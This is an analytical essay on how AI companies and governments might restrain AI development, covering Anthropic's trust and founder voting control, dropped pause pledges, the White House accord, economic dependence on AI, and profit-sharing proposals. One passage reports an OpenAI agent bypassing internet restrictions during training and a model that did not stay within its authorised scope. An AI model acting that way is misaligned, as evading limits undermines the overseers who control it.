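| Three | The trust alone |
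| Three | Other stockholders, among whom the seven co-founders have 50.1 per cent of the vote |
| One | The trust nominates, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent |

The trust cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. To replace him, the trust's three directors would need a fourth vote from a director whom the founders had elected or accepted. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee that must approve the seventh director. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to give that approval but exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

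The trust's visible work has been choosing people. By October 2026 its directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes how the trust's fourth seat was empty and the chief executive could break ties. The trust therefore had a majority of the seats but not of the votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The three directors' backgrounds fit that description, though experienced managers may be better than researchers at standing up to a chief executive.

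Stockholders can also change the trust. Most amendments need the trustees' consent, but a large enough majority of stockholders can act without it. The required majority was due to grow over time. Morley and colleagues call this provision a failsafe against the trustees. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, cited it as a reason to doubt the trust's power. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot easily judge how secure the trust is.

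Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's stock market filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the founders' 50.1 per cent counted towards a required majority of m per cent, they would need this share of the remaining votes:

(m − 50.1) / 49.9

They would need about a third of the other votes for a two-thirds majority, and 70 per cent of them for an 85 per cent majority. These thresholds are only examples, but they show why the unpublished number matters.

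### Promises that became expensive

Both companies have also made promises that do not depend on who sits on the board. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 dropped it in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

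Anthropic has a reasonable argument for the change, since a less careful developer may take the lead if one stops alone. But a promise to pause would be most useful when developers are nearly level, because they are most tempted to cut corners then. Anthropic kept itself free to continue in that situation.

Later in the year both companies did pause some work, although no law specifically required it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

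In September an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

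Shelving a major model is expensive, so OpenAI's decision to do so is good evidence that a company will sometimes put safety before revenue. It is weaker evidence that companies can bind themselves in advance, because OpenAI acted after things had gone wrong and decided for itself what to pause and when to resume.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

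Evaluators inside a company could learn about a problem before its managers decided whether to disclose it. How much they could do about it would depend on who paid them, whether the company could dismiss them, and whether they could publish their findings without permission. Anthropic kept this pledge in its October filing, but on Mowshowitz's reading it would slow down only if the whole industry did.

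Companies that want to slow down may face pressure from the government as well as competitors. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) recounts that in September President Trump threatened AI developers with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

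The accord also approves regular meetings between the companies on safety standards, and Austin compares this approval to a soft waiver of competition law. She argues that the administration can approve the cooperation it likes and still threaten to prosecute companies that agree to slow down. The morning after the signing, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, revealed that the agency was investigating several signatories. Days later, Trump appointed him to a task force that manages the government's relations with the companies.

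The steps reported by late October were mostly preparations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They modelled it on FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it, while the new body has no such supervisor. The accord's call for a board committee required little change at OpenAI, which already had a safety committee. Anthropic also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. The outside auditors and evaluators would be a much bigger change, but a restated pledge is not evidence that they have started work.

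### How these arrangements do on the four tests

The table separates the states' agreements with OpenAI from its internal structure, because they do better on two of the four tests.

| Arrangement | Information | Independence | Consequences | Survival under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit | Good: the safety chair can attend all company board meetings | Weak: the two boards can overlap heavily | Strong on paper: it can halt releases and replace directors | Gave way in 2023, before the new rules |
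| The states' agreements with OpenAI | Fair: advance notice, and regular meetings with California | Good, despite the state's economic interest | Fair: the states can go to court | Good on paper: OpenAI cannot end California's alone |
| Anthropic's trust | Fair: the company can refuse some requests | Fair: no financial stake, but stockholders can enforce and amend the trust | Limited: it fills three seats alone | Uncertain: the majority needed to overrule it is secret |
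| Company pauses and pledges | Poor without outside evaluators | None | None, unless the company acts | Poor: Anthropic dropped its pause pledge |

OpenAI's nonprofit has stronger formal powers than Anthropic's trust, particularly over individual releases. Anthropic's trustees have the advantage of being separate from the board they help elect. Neither body has publicly stopped its company from doing something profitable that management wanted to do, apart from the OpenAI board's failed attempt to replace Altman. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in La Nación, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

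### Speed, expertise and later laws

Companies can act much faster than governments. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, and California sued 90 days later. Companies also know more about their own systems. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model the public had never used, because of internal tests. A regulator without access to those tests could hardly have made the same decision.

Voluntary commitments can later become harder to break. In September 2024 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit gave its safety committee authority over how the company develops and releases models. A year later California wrote that authority into an agreement that OpenAI cannot end on its own. The state could build on an existing safety procedure instead of inventing one. Similarly, SB 53 required large developers to publish safety frameworks, which some already did voluntarily.

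This is the best argument for self-restraint, but it depends on the state stepping in before the company changes its mind. Jennings and Bonta had leverage over OpenAI because it was a nonprofit that wanted to restructure. They had no similar leverage when Anthropic, which was never a nonprofit, rewrote its pause pledge.

### Growing claims on the company

A promise also becomes harder to keep as a company takes on more obligations. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. The $69.8 billion due within 12 months is slightly more than a year's revenue. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before its stock market listing, so it could afford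 to pause for a few months but not to stop growing for several years.

The filing adds to this concern. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A long slowdown would conflict with that plan and with the payments the company owes.

Anthropic's founders have protected themselves from stockholder pressure. They own about 10 per cent of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), but a special share gives them 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters that come before stockholders. Anthropic's filing warns investors that the company's decisions may conflict with their financial interests, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports. Voting control makes it easier for the founders to put safety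 before profit, but it also leaves a great deal to the judgement of seven people. If they decided that racing ahead was best for humanity, ordinary stockholders could not outvote them, and the trust might not find the fourth vote it needed to replace the chief executive.

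## Why is the economic system around AI hard to change?

Anthropic has promised its suppliers so much money that it can hardly afford to stop growing. Governments similarly depend on the AI industry for investment and taxes, and a country that gave these up might see them go to a rival.

### Why governments look after investors

In 1977 Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, described this dependence as the "privileged position of business". Politicians need companies to build factories and hire people but can't order them to, so they offer inducements. In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland sees the same pattern in Elon Musk's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a factory.

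Lindblom took the argument further in *The Market as Prison* (1982). If a policy lowers expected profits, investors spend less, some people lose their jobs and voters blame the government. Nobody has to organise or intend this punishment. Officials learn to expect it, so they drop many reforms before anyone proposes them in public.

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) tested the logic of this theory with a formal model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*. They found that, with the right taxes and transfers, a government could divide consumption between workers and owners in almost any way without reducing private investment. One such tax applies to profits that owners take out of a company but not to profits they reinvest.

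Suppose a company has $100 of profit that it could reinvest to have $110 next year. With a 20 per cent tax on withdrawals, the owners can have $80 now or $88 next year. Waiting still earns them 10 per cent, as it would without the tax, so they have no reason to invest less. But if the government announces today that the tax will start next year, they can have $100 now or $88 later, so they will take the money out. Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that such policies reduce investment when people expect them, but not once they are in place. *Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (Wallerstein and Przeworski, 1995) found that this holds even if investors can move their money abroad.

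That result concerns taxes, whereas a safety rule that delays a product lowers the return on the investment itself, so it could reduce investment even after it takes effect. The point about expectations may still apply, because years of argument over a possible rule could deter investors more than a settled rule would.

Evidence from real governments suggests that their dependence on business investment constrains politicians, but that politicians can often overcome this constraint. Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, studied 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984. Governments tended to cut corporate taxes when business investment was low, especially during economic crises, but the effect was small.

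Competition among AI developers also makes it harder for them to punish a government by cutting investment. A developer that did so in protest at a safety rule would fall behind competitors that accepted it. But companies can more easily escape a rule that applies only to firms based in one country, because they can build elsewhere.

### How much of the American economy depends on AI?

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest pace in three years. Business spending on equipment grew at a rate of 21.8 per cent, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). Investment in information processing equipment rose 37.4 per cent on the first estimate, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

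AI's net contribution is smaller than these numbers suggest, partly because so much of the hardware is imported. Analysts quoted in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off growth. Statisticians count an imported chip as investment and then subtract it as an import, so buying it leaves GDP roughly unchanged rather than reducing it. If a company spends $100 billion on a data centre, including $60 billion on foreign chips, GDP rises by the other $40 billion.

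AI may also have displaced other investment. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that AI accounts for almost all the growth in investment, while spending on buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. Some businesses can't find construction workers. If AI companies built less, some construction workers would move to other projects, although probably not straight away.

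The stock market depends on AI much more than economic output does. According to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026), the industry makes up about 3.6 per cent of the economy. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, says in a draft resolution that AI-related shares have produced as much as 75 per cent of the returns on the S&P 500 index since October 2022. He also says that ten or fewer AI-related firms are worth over $27 trillion, more than 80 per cent of a year's GDP. Those firms earn much of their money abroad, so the comparison with GDP exaggerates their place in the American economy. But a fall in their value would still hurt American savers. It would also reduce spending, because, according to Reuters, most of the recent growth in consumption came from richer households whose shares had gone up.

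Investors saw this in November, when AI shares lost about $500 billion in value during the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, then soared when the company reinstated him (Zahn, *US economy grew more in 3rd quarter than previously estimated*). President Trump, who had lobbied for the chief executive's return, sees AI as driving the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

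The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has estimated what a serious AI slump would cost. In its scenario, disappointing profits lead companies to cut AI investment, and share prices drop steeply. By 2028 American output would be 1.8 per cent lower than otherwise and world output 1.1 per cent lower, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). For the United States that is roughly $600 billion a year. An IMF official thought even this was unlikely to cause a global recession. A president would still want to avoid it, but a rule that delayed some models by a few months would do far less damage than the collapse of the whole boom that the IMF describes.

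### Can Congress promise not to rescue AI companies?

If investors expect the government to rescue AI companies, they will charge those companies too little interest. If a company has a 10 per cent chance of failing and repaying nothing, a lender needs about 11 per cent interest to break even. If the government is certain to repay the loan, the lender can charge almost nothing, and the company can borrow far more than its prospects justify.

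OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal backstop for the company's borrowing in November 2025 and withdrew the idea within a day. The White House ruled out a bailout, as Quartz reported, and pointed out that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models. Having several developers is a good reason not to save one that fails alone, but that reason is much weaker if they all get into trouble together, which is more likely when they share suppliers and investors.

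On 29 October 2026, Casar, Maxine Waters and 11 other House Democrats introduced a resolution against rescuing insolvent AI companies. It would put the House on record against emergency loans, debt guarantees and injections of public capital, including for banks that lent to the industry. Failed companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy, and help would go to workers and pension savers. Casar wants a vote early in the next Congress, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution in the Senate.

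The House can pass its resolution without the president's signature because the resolution isn't binding, but a future House can ignore it for the same reason. In September 2008 the House voted down a rescue for the banks. Share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later, which is a strong example of Lindblom's argument. A law would be harder to abandon than a resolution. After that crisis Congress barred the Federal Reserve from making emergency loans to a single failing firm, though the Fed can still lend through programmes open to many firms.

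A government can also help an industry without giving it money. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use legal scholar Cheryl Block's term "covert bailout" for looser regulation, tax relief or protection from competition that props up struggling businesses. Their main example is a bill to speed up energy and data centre projects, which the Senate passed in November. They also cite a White House request that agencies limit companies' liability for cyberattacks. Calling all of this a bailout stretches the word, because faster permits would help other industries too. Limits on liability are more worrying, because they would make lawsuits a weaker check on AI companies whether or not the boom ended.

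### A game between two countries

A government might accept the economic cost of strict rules if other governments did the same. Suppose countries A and B each decide every year whether to keep strict AI safety rules or loosen them to attract developers. Each entry in the table gives A's payoff first and then B's, on an arbitrary scale.

| | B stays strict | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| A stays strict | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
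| A loosens | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gains a point by loosening its rules whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both loosen their rules and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if neither did.

Playing the game every year can change the result, because each country can respond to what the other did. Let δ be the value a government puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's, so that with a δ of 0.9, ten points next year are worth nine today. Suppose both countries start out strict, and each will loosen its rules for good if the other does. Staying strict gives A 3 points every year. Loosening gives it 4 this year and 2 in every later year. A does at least as well by staying strict if

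3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. A government only has to care about next year half as much as it cares about this one.

That condition is easy to meet, but it becomes harder if a short lead in AI is very valuable. If loosening alone brought 10 points instead of 4, δ would have to be at least 7/8. A government that thought one good year could give it a permanent lead might not fear retaliation, because its rival would never catch up enough to retaliate.

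Verification matters because a country can't respond to a violation it hasn't noticed. If B takes k years to discover that A has loosened its rules, A collects 4 points in each of those years, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/2. δ then has to be at least 0.71 for a two-year delay and at least 0.87 for a five-year delay. Inspectors who find violations sooner therefore make restraint easier to maintain, even if they can't punish anyone.

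The size of a country's market also matters. Suppose A lets foreign developers sell to its people only if they follow A's rules. If B loosens its own rules and its developers lose their customers in A, B might end up with 2 points instead of 4, so it would do better to stay strict. If A were a small country, B might lose only half a point and would loosen its rules anyway. The EU's AI Act relies on the size of the European market in this way, since it covers foreign companies that sell their models there.

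### What happened to the global minimum tax?

Governments have already tried to end a similar competition over corporate taxes. For decades they cut their rates to attract multinational companies, and each cut put pressure on other governments to do the same. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 per cent tax in every country where they operate.

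The agreement works because other countries can collect the tax that a tax haven doesn't. Suppose a company makes €1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent, or €50 million. The company's home country can charge the missing 10 per cent, or €100 million. The tax haven gains little by keeping its rate low, since the company pays €150 million either way. The haven can collect the full amount if it raises its rate to 15 per cent. Ireland, which had attracted American technology companies with a rate of 12.5 per cent, now charges large groups 15 per cent.

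Exemptions have weakened the deal. Companies can exclude profit equal to a share of their payroll and of the value of their buildings and equipment, eventually 5 per cent of each. A data centre worth €10 billion would let a company exclude €500 million of profit a year. In the example, that would cut the extra tax from €100 million to €50 million, so countries can still compete for data centres by lowering their taxes.

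The United States obtained a much larger exemption. Trump rejected the agreement in January 2025, and Congress began preparing a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied it to American companies. The other G7 countries conceded that June. In January 2026 the wider group of countries agreed to exempt multinationals with American parent companies from the rules that let a country tax low-taxed profits earned in other countries. Countries can still impose a 15 per cent minimum tax on what these multinationals earn within their own borders. The American government argued that it already had its own minimum tax on foreign profits.

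The case is encouraging for international cooperation in general, because dozens of countries changed their laws and former tax havens lost much of their reason to undercut the others. It is much less encouraging for AI, because the country that won the exemption is home to most of the largest AI companies and could threaten the same kind of retaliation against a joint safety rule.

### Countries that rent their AI

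Most countries have much less to bargain with than the United States. Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026) reports that the United States and China accounted for more than 75 per cent of net AI-related imports in 2025, while Taiwan and South Korea supplied almost two-thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) notes that demand for AI is lifting economies in this supply chain. A country that makes essential chips has some leverage over AI companies, but one that neither makes chips nor owns many mostly rents its AI from abroad.

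The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato asks in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) whether democracies can govern a technology whose main infrastructure lies outside their control. His example is the EU, which is a leader in regulating digital markets but depends heavily on foreign providers for AI infrastructure. This makes it harder for an EU regulator to withdraw a model. It also leaves Europe exposed if a provider's own government puts pressure on the provider. In May 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court.

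A country that builds data centres at home can still depend on foreign companies. If an American cloud company runs the building and Nvidia supplies the chips, the host country gains jobs and some legal authority over the site but can't replace either firm. It could reduce this dependence more cheaply by making sure public services can switch between providers, or by sharing publicly owned computing capacity with its neighbours.

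### The pull of rivalry between the United States and China

American politicians often object that strict AI rules would let China pull ahead. The strength of this objection depends partly on what each country wants. In the game above, both countries preferred joint restraint because each cared about its own payoff. If they cared only about the gap between their payoffs, joint restraint would be worth 3 − 3 = 0 and a race would be worth 2 − 2 = 0, so neither would have any reason to make a deal. An agreement can therefore benefit countries that fear an accident that would hurt both of them, but not countries that see AI purely as a contest.

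An agreement would also need verification. Computer chips are among the easier things to count because few companies make them, but the American government has still struggled to track them. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major customer of Nvidia, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China, according to Lau and colleagues. Members of Congress have responded by pushing for tighter export controls.

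Those controls can slow China down, but they also give it a reason to build its own chip industry. If China succeeds, the United States will lose a source of information and leverage that could have supported a future agreement. Supporters of the controls reply that China would want its own chips anyway. They are probably right, so what matters is how much the controls speed up that effort.

### Is capitalism the cause?

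Some critics think all these pressures come from the economic system. The journalist Garrison Lovely summed up the conflict as capitalism versus humanity in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), a cover essay for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. A machine that could do any job would save its owner an enormous amount in wages. If it also put everyone in danger, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Economists call this an externality, as when a factory pollutes a river. A company that expects to keep the profits and share the danger will take more risks than the public would choose.

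One reply is that states without shareholders have built dangerous technology too. The Soviet Union developed nuclear and biological weapons and had a terrible safety record. Anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded seven years later. The Manhattan Project wasn't a commercial venture either, although a capitalist country ran it. China's government sets national goals for AI and directs some of the investment, and the country's developers are also racing.

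China is an imperfect test of this reply because Alibaba and DeepSeek are private companies that compete for customers, so their behaviour doesn't show how AI would develop without a profit motive. The Soviet examples are better evidence that rivalry between states can cause recklessness. But they come mostly from weapons and energy, which governments wanted for their own purposes, whereas much of today's AI spending goes on products for businesses and consumers.

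Governments also have more reasons than companies to hesitate. They may want military advantage and economic growth from AI, but they also worry about unemployment and unrest. A minister who spent as much on data centres as the largest technology firms do would have to explain why the money had not gone to schools or tax cuts, while executives can justify the same spending by the profits they expect. Lovely is therefore probably right that capitalism speeds up AI development and pushes risk onto other people. His argument is weaker if he means that ending capitalism would end the race, since governments would still fear one another.

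### Who would have to agree to share the gains?

Several reforms would leave companies and markets in place but spread the profits more widely. They face different obstacles.

| Proposal | Who must agree | Who can block it | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | A company's directors | The same directors, or later ones who want to drop it | OpenAI's old cap on investors' returns |
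| Tax on capital or computing | A legislature, and ideally other countries | The president, courts and trading partners | Taxes on digital services |
| Public wealth fund | A legislature, or voters in a referendum | Politicians who want the money now, and companies that won't give up shares | Alaska's and Norway's oil funds |
| Publicly owned AI | A legislature willing to pay every year | Legislators, and suppliers who control the chips | Switzerland's Apertus model |

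Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed the windfall clause, a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. In *The Windfall Clause* they measure profits against the output of the whole world economy. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets:

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of that slice given away |
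|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 per cent | 0 |
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1 to 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Above 10 per cent | 50 per cent |

If world output is $120 trillion, a company with $3 trillion in profit would pay nothing on the first $120 billion, 1 per cent on the next $1,080 billion ($10.8 billion) and 20 per cent on the remaining $1,800 billion ($360 billion). The total is $370.8 billion, about 12 per cent of its profit. A company that made $240 billion, an enormous profit by today's standards, would pay only $1.2 billion. Anthropic would have paid nothing for the first half of 2026, when, according to Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026), it made an operating loss of $693 million.

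Early payments under a windfall clause are deliberately low, so directors can sign at little cost while nobody knows which company will win. American law also gives them considerable freedom to make donations. But the clause would become expensive just when the company was powerful enough to resist it. OpenAI once limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit, and it dropped the limit in its 2025 restructuring. A windfall clause would need to be a contract that someone outside the company could enforce. It would also pay nothing if competition kept every developer's profits low.

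### Taxing capital or computing

A tax doesn't depend on a company's generosity. Przeworski and Wallerstein's result suggests first taxing the profits that owners take out of their companies, since this would leave AI developers free to invest. Such a tax would raise little while AI companies reinvest nearly everything, and more once they start paying their owners. A wealth tax would raise money sooner, but courts might strike it down. The US Constitution requires "direct" taxes to be divided among the states by population, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether a wealth tax is one.

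Governments could also tax the use of AI. In 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that companies pay the government about 3 per cent of the revenue they earn when people use their models. Based on its revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would pay about $509 million a quarter, or $2 billion a year. That is small compared with the US federal government's spending of around $7 trillion a year, and it could not come close to replacing taxes on wages if many people lost their jobs.

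A tax on computing capacity would be harder to avoid through accounting, since a data centre is difficult to hide. But it would fall equally on a hospital and an advertising firm, and also on companies that are losing money. Developers could also build their data centres in another country. A government can reduce that problem by taxing according to where the customer is, as sales taxes do.

Taxing companies based on where their customers are causes disputes with trading partners. Several European countries tax large online platforms on revenue from local users, and American governments have repeatedly threatened them with tariffs in response. Canada cancelled a similar tax in June 2025, just before the first payments were due, because Trump had broken off trade talks over it. A country that depends heavily on American trade may therefore be unable to tax American AI companies even when its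 parliament supports doing so.

### Giving the public a share

A public wealth fund owns investments on behalf of citizens and either saves the returns or pays them out. Alaskan voters created one in 1976 by amending the state constitution, which requires at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties to go into the fund. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend. The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto.

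An AI fund would need assets, and private investors already own the AI companies. Alaska and Norway, by contrast, had legal rights over their oil before companies pumped it. The government would have to buy shares, collect them as a tax or accept them as gifts. OpenAI's chief executive has offered the US government a 5 per cent stake, according to Townhall. At OpenAI's spring 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 4 per cent of its value each year, each American would get about $5 a year.

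Paying every American $1,000 a year would cost about $340 billion. At a 4% annual payout, the fund would need $8.5 trillion, nearly a third of the $27 trillion that Casar's group of AI-related firms is worth. No owner would give up that stake voluntarily, and buying it would leave the federal government with little willingness to borrow for anything else.

A large fund could also make the companies harder to restrain. If every household's dividend depended on Nvidia's and OpenAI's profits, voters would lose money whenever a regulator delayed a model. Townhall, discussing the proposed stake in OpenAI, asks whether a government would let a company fail if it owned part of it. Norway largely avoids this conflict because its fund invests only abroad. The United States could not easily copy that, since so many leading AI companies are American. It could instead hold a broad mix of shares, so that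 no single company mattered much to the dividend.

### Publicly owned AI

A government could build its own AI instead of sharing in private profits. In 2025, Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model, along with details of its training data and methods. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, though building it depends on future funding. Public projects like these can give researchers and small companies an alternative to the big cloud providers. They also give officials access to people with experience training models.

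Public AI labs are much smaller than the companies they would compete with. OpenAI alone planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and a legislature would have to approve comparable sums every year for a public lab to keep up. The lab would also still need chips from a company like Nvidia, whose chips run the computer that trained the public model Apertus.

Taking over an existing developer would avoid starting from scratch, but the American government would have to pay its owners fair compensation, which for OpenAI could be $852 billion or more. Key employees could also leave. Several governments could split the cost of a new laboratory, as European countries have done with CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, but each would want a say in what the new laboratory built.

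Public ownership of an AI lab would remove shareholders' interest in rushing, and a legislature could demand to see everything the lab did. But the lab would still answer to a government that has rivals abroad and reasons to watch its own citizens. The Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic for refusing surveillance work, so Americans might reasonably want a publicly owned lab to have independent directors, and courts that can hear complaints about how officials used its models.

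## Should AI safety bring in people beyond technical experts?

Laws, taxes and international agreements on AI need support from people who don't work on it. Researchers and campaigners disagree about whether these people should help specialists define the dangers, and about which of them to invite.

### Who has shaped the debate?

AI safety grew out of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Many of its researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, often alongside friends and partners who work for AI companies, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in Transformer, a publication about AI. Many AI safety non-profits depend on donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each donation. Transformer gets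 most of its money from one of these donors.

Co-authorship on academic papers gives a rough measure of how closed the AI safety field is. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) compared AI safety with AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased decisions. They examined who had written with whom on 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83 per cent of the links between co-authors were within one field or the other. Only 5 per cent of the papers provided more than 85 per cent of the links between the two fields.

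The divide is less complete than these figures suggest. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords and found that 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. But the study left out the online forums where safety researchers publish much of their work, and those forums may be more closed than the conferences.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) found that safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of accepted papers over six years and overtook ethics. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities. These papers could still protect those communities, since a method for controlling a powerful model might help everyone. But a safeguard can work worse for some groups than for others, and researchers who don't look for such differences won't find them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes AI research as a whole, not only safety,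 as dominated by White and Asian, English-speaking men.

### What the field's own members said

Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). Eight thought the field was too insular. Some said colleagues dismissed AI ethics too quickly or ignored the social sciences, and others disliked the jargon. Three thought the field had long underestimated public outreach and government policy, and three thought it was too close to the AI companies. Concern about safety had helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The researcher Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might suspect a mistake.

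McLean did not choose a representative sample, and nobody from MIRI was available. He also counted only the people who raised a point, so the other nine didn't necessarily disagree about insularity. Since then, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field has responded to criticism by taking in more work on governance and on the safety of whole systems.

In a closed community, people who trust each other can share results in a day, while even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper. But their work gets weaker criticism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that close networks gave the AI safety community influence but risked making its members think alike. The paper proposes that researchers publish enough of their methods and data for outsiders to challenge their claims,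 although this would still give outsiders no part in the field's decisions.

### Four arguments for letting others in

People who want a wider debate give several reasons, which support including different groups. One is that people have a right to a say in decisions that could put them out of work or kill them, whatever they know about machine learning. Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger ask in *A shrinking path to safety* (Edinburgh Futures Institute, 2023) whose values AI should follow and who decides which risks are acceptable. Technical training can't settle either question. This argument gives priority to the people with the most to lose, including those outside the countries where AI companies are based. They would also need some power over the decisions, since a company can ignore a consultation. But a catastrophe could affect everyone on Earth, so in practice most people would have to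 take part through representatives.

Outsiders may also know things that experts miss. Vallor and Luger cite engineers who designed seat belts and crash-test dummies for the average male body, leaving women much more likely to die in crashes. During the Covid pandemic, devices that measure oxygen in the blood often missed dangerously low levels in patients with darker skin. This argument implies that the field should choose people for what they know, which might include a nurse, a security specialist or a historian. Experts could listen to them without giving up any control. The argument is stronger for the human side of safety, such as how tired staff come to skip a check, than for systems more capable than people, because nobody has experience of those.

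A third reason is that rules need consent to last. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included transparency requirements that safety advocates had wanted, but Trump rescinded it. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) cites the order as an insider success that proved fragile. If the aim is to make rules last, the most important people to include are likely opponents, such as sceptical politicians and the businesses that would have to comply. But public participation isn't always necessary. Central bankers in many countries have set interest rates for decades without asking voters, though usually under a law that elected politicians passed.

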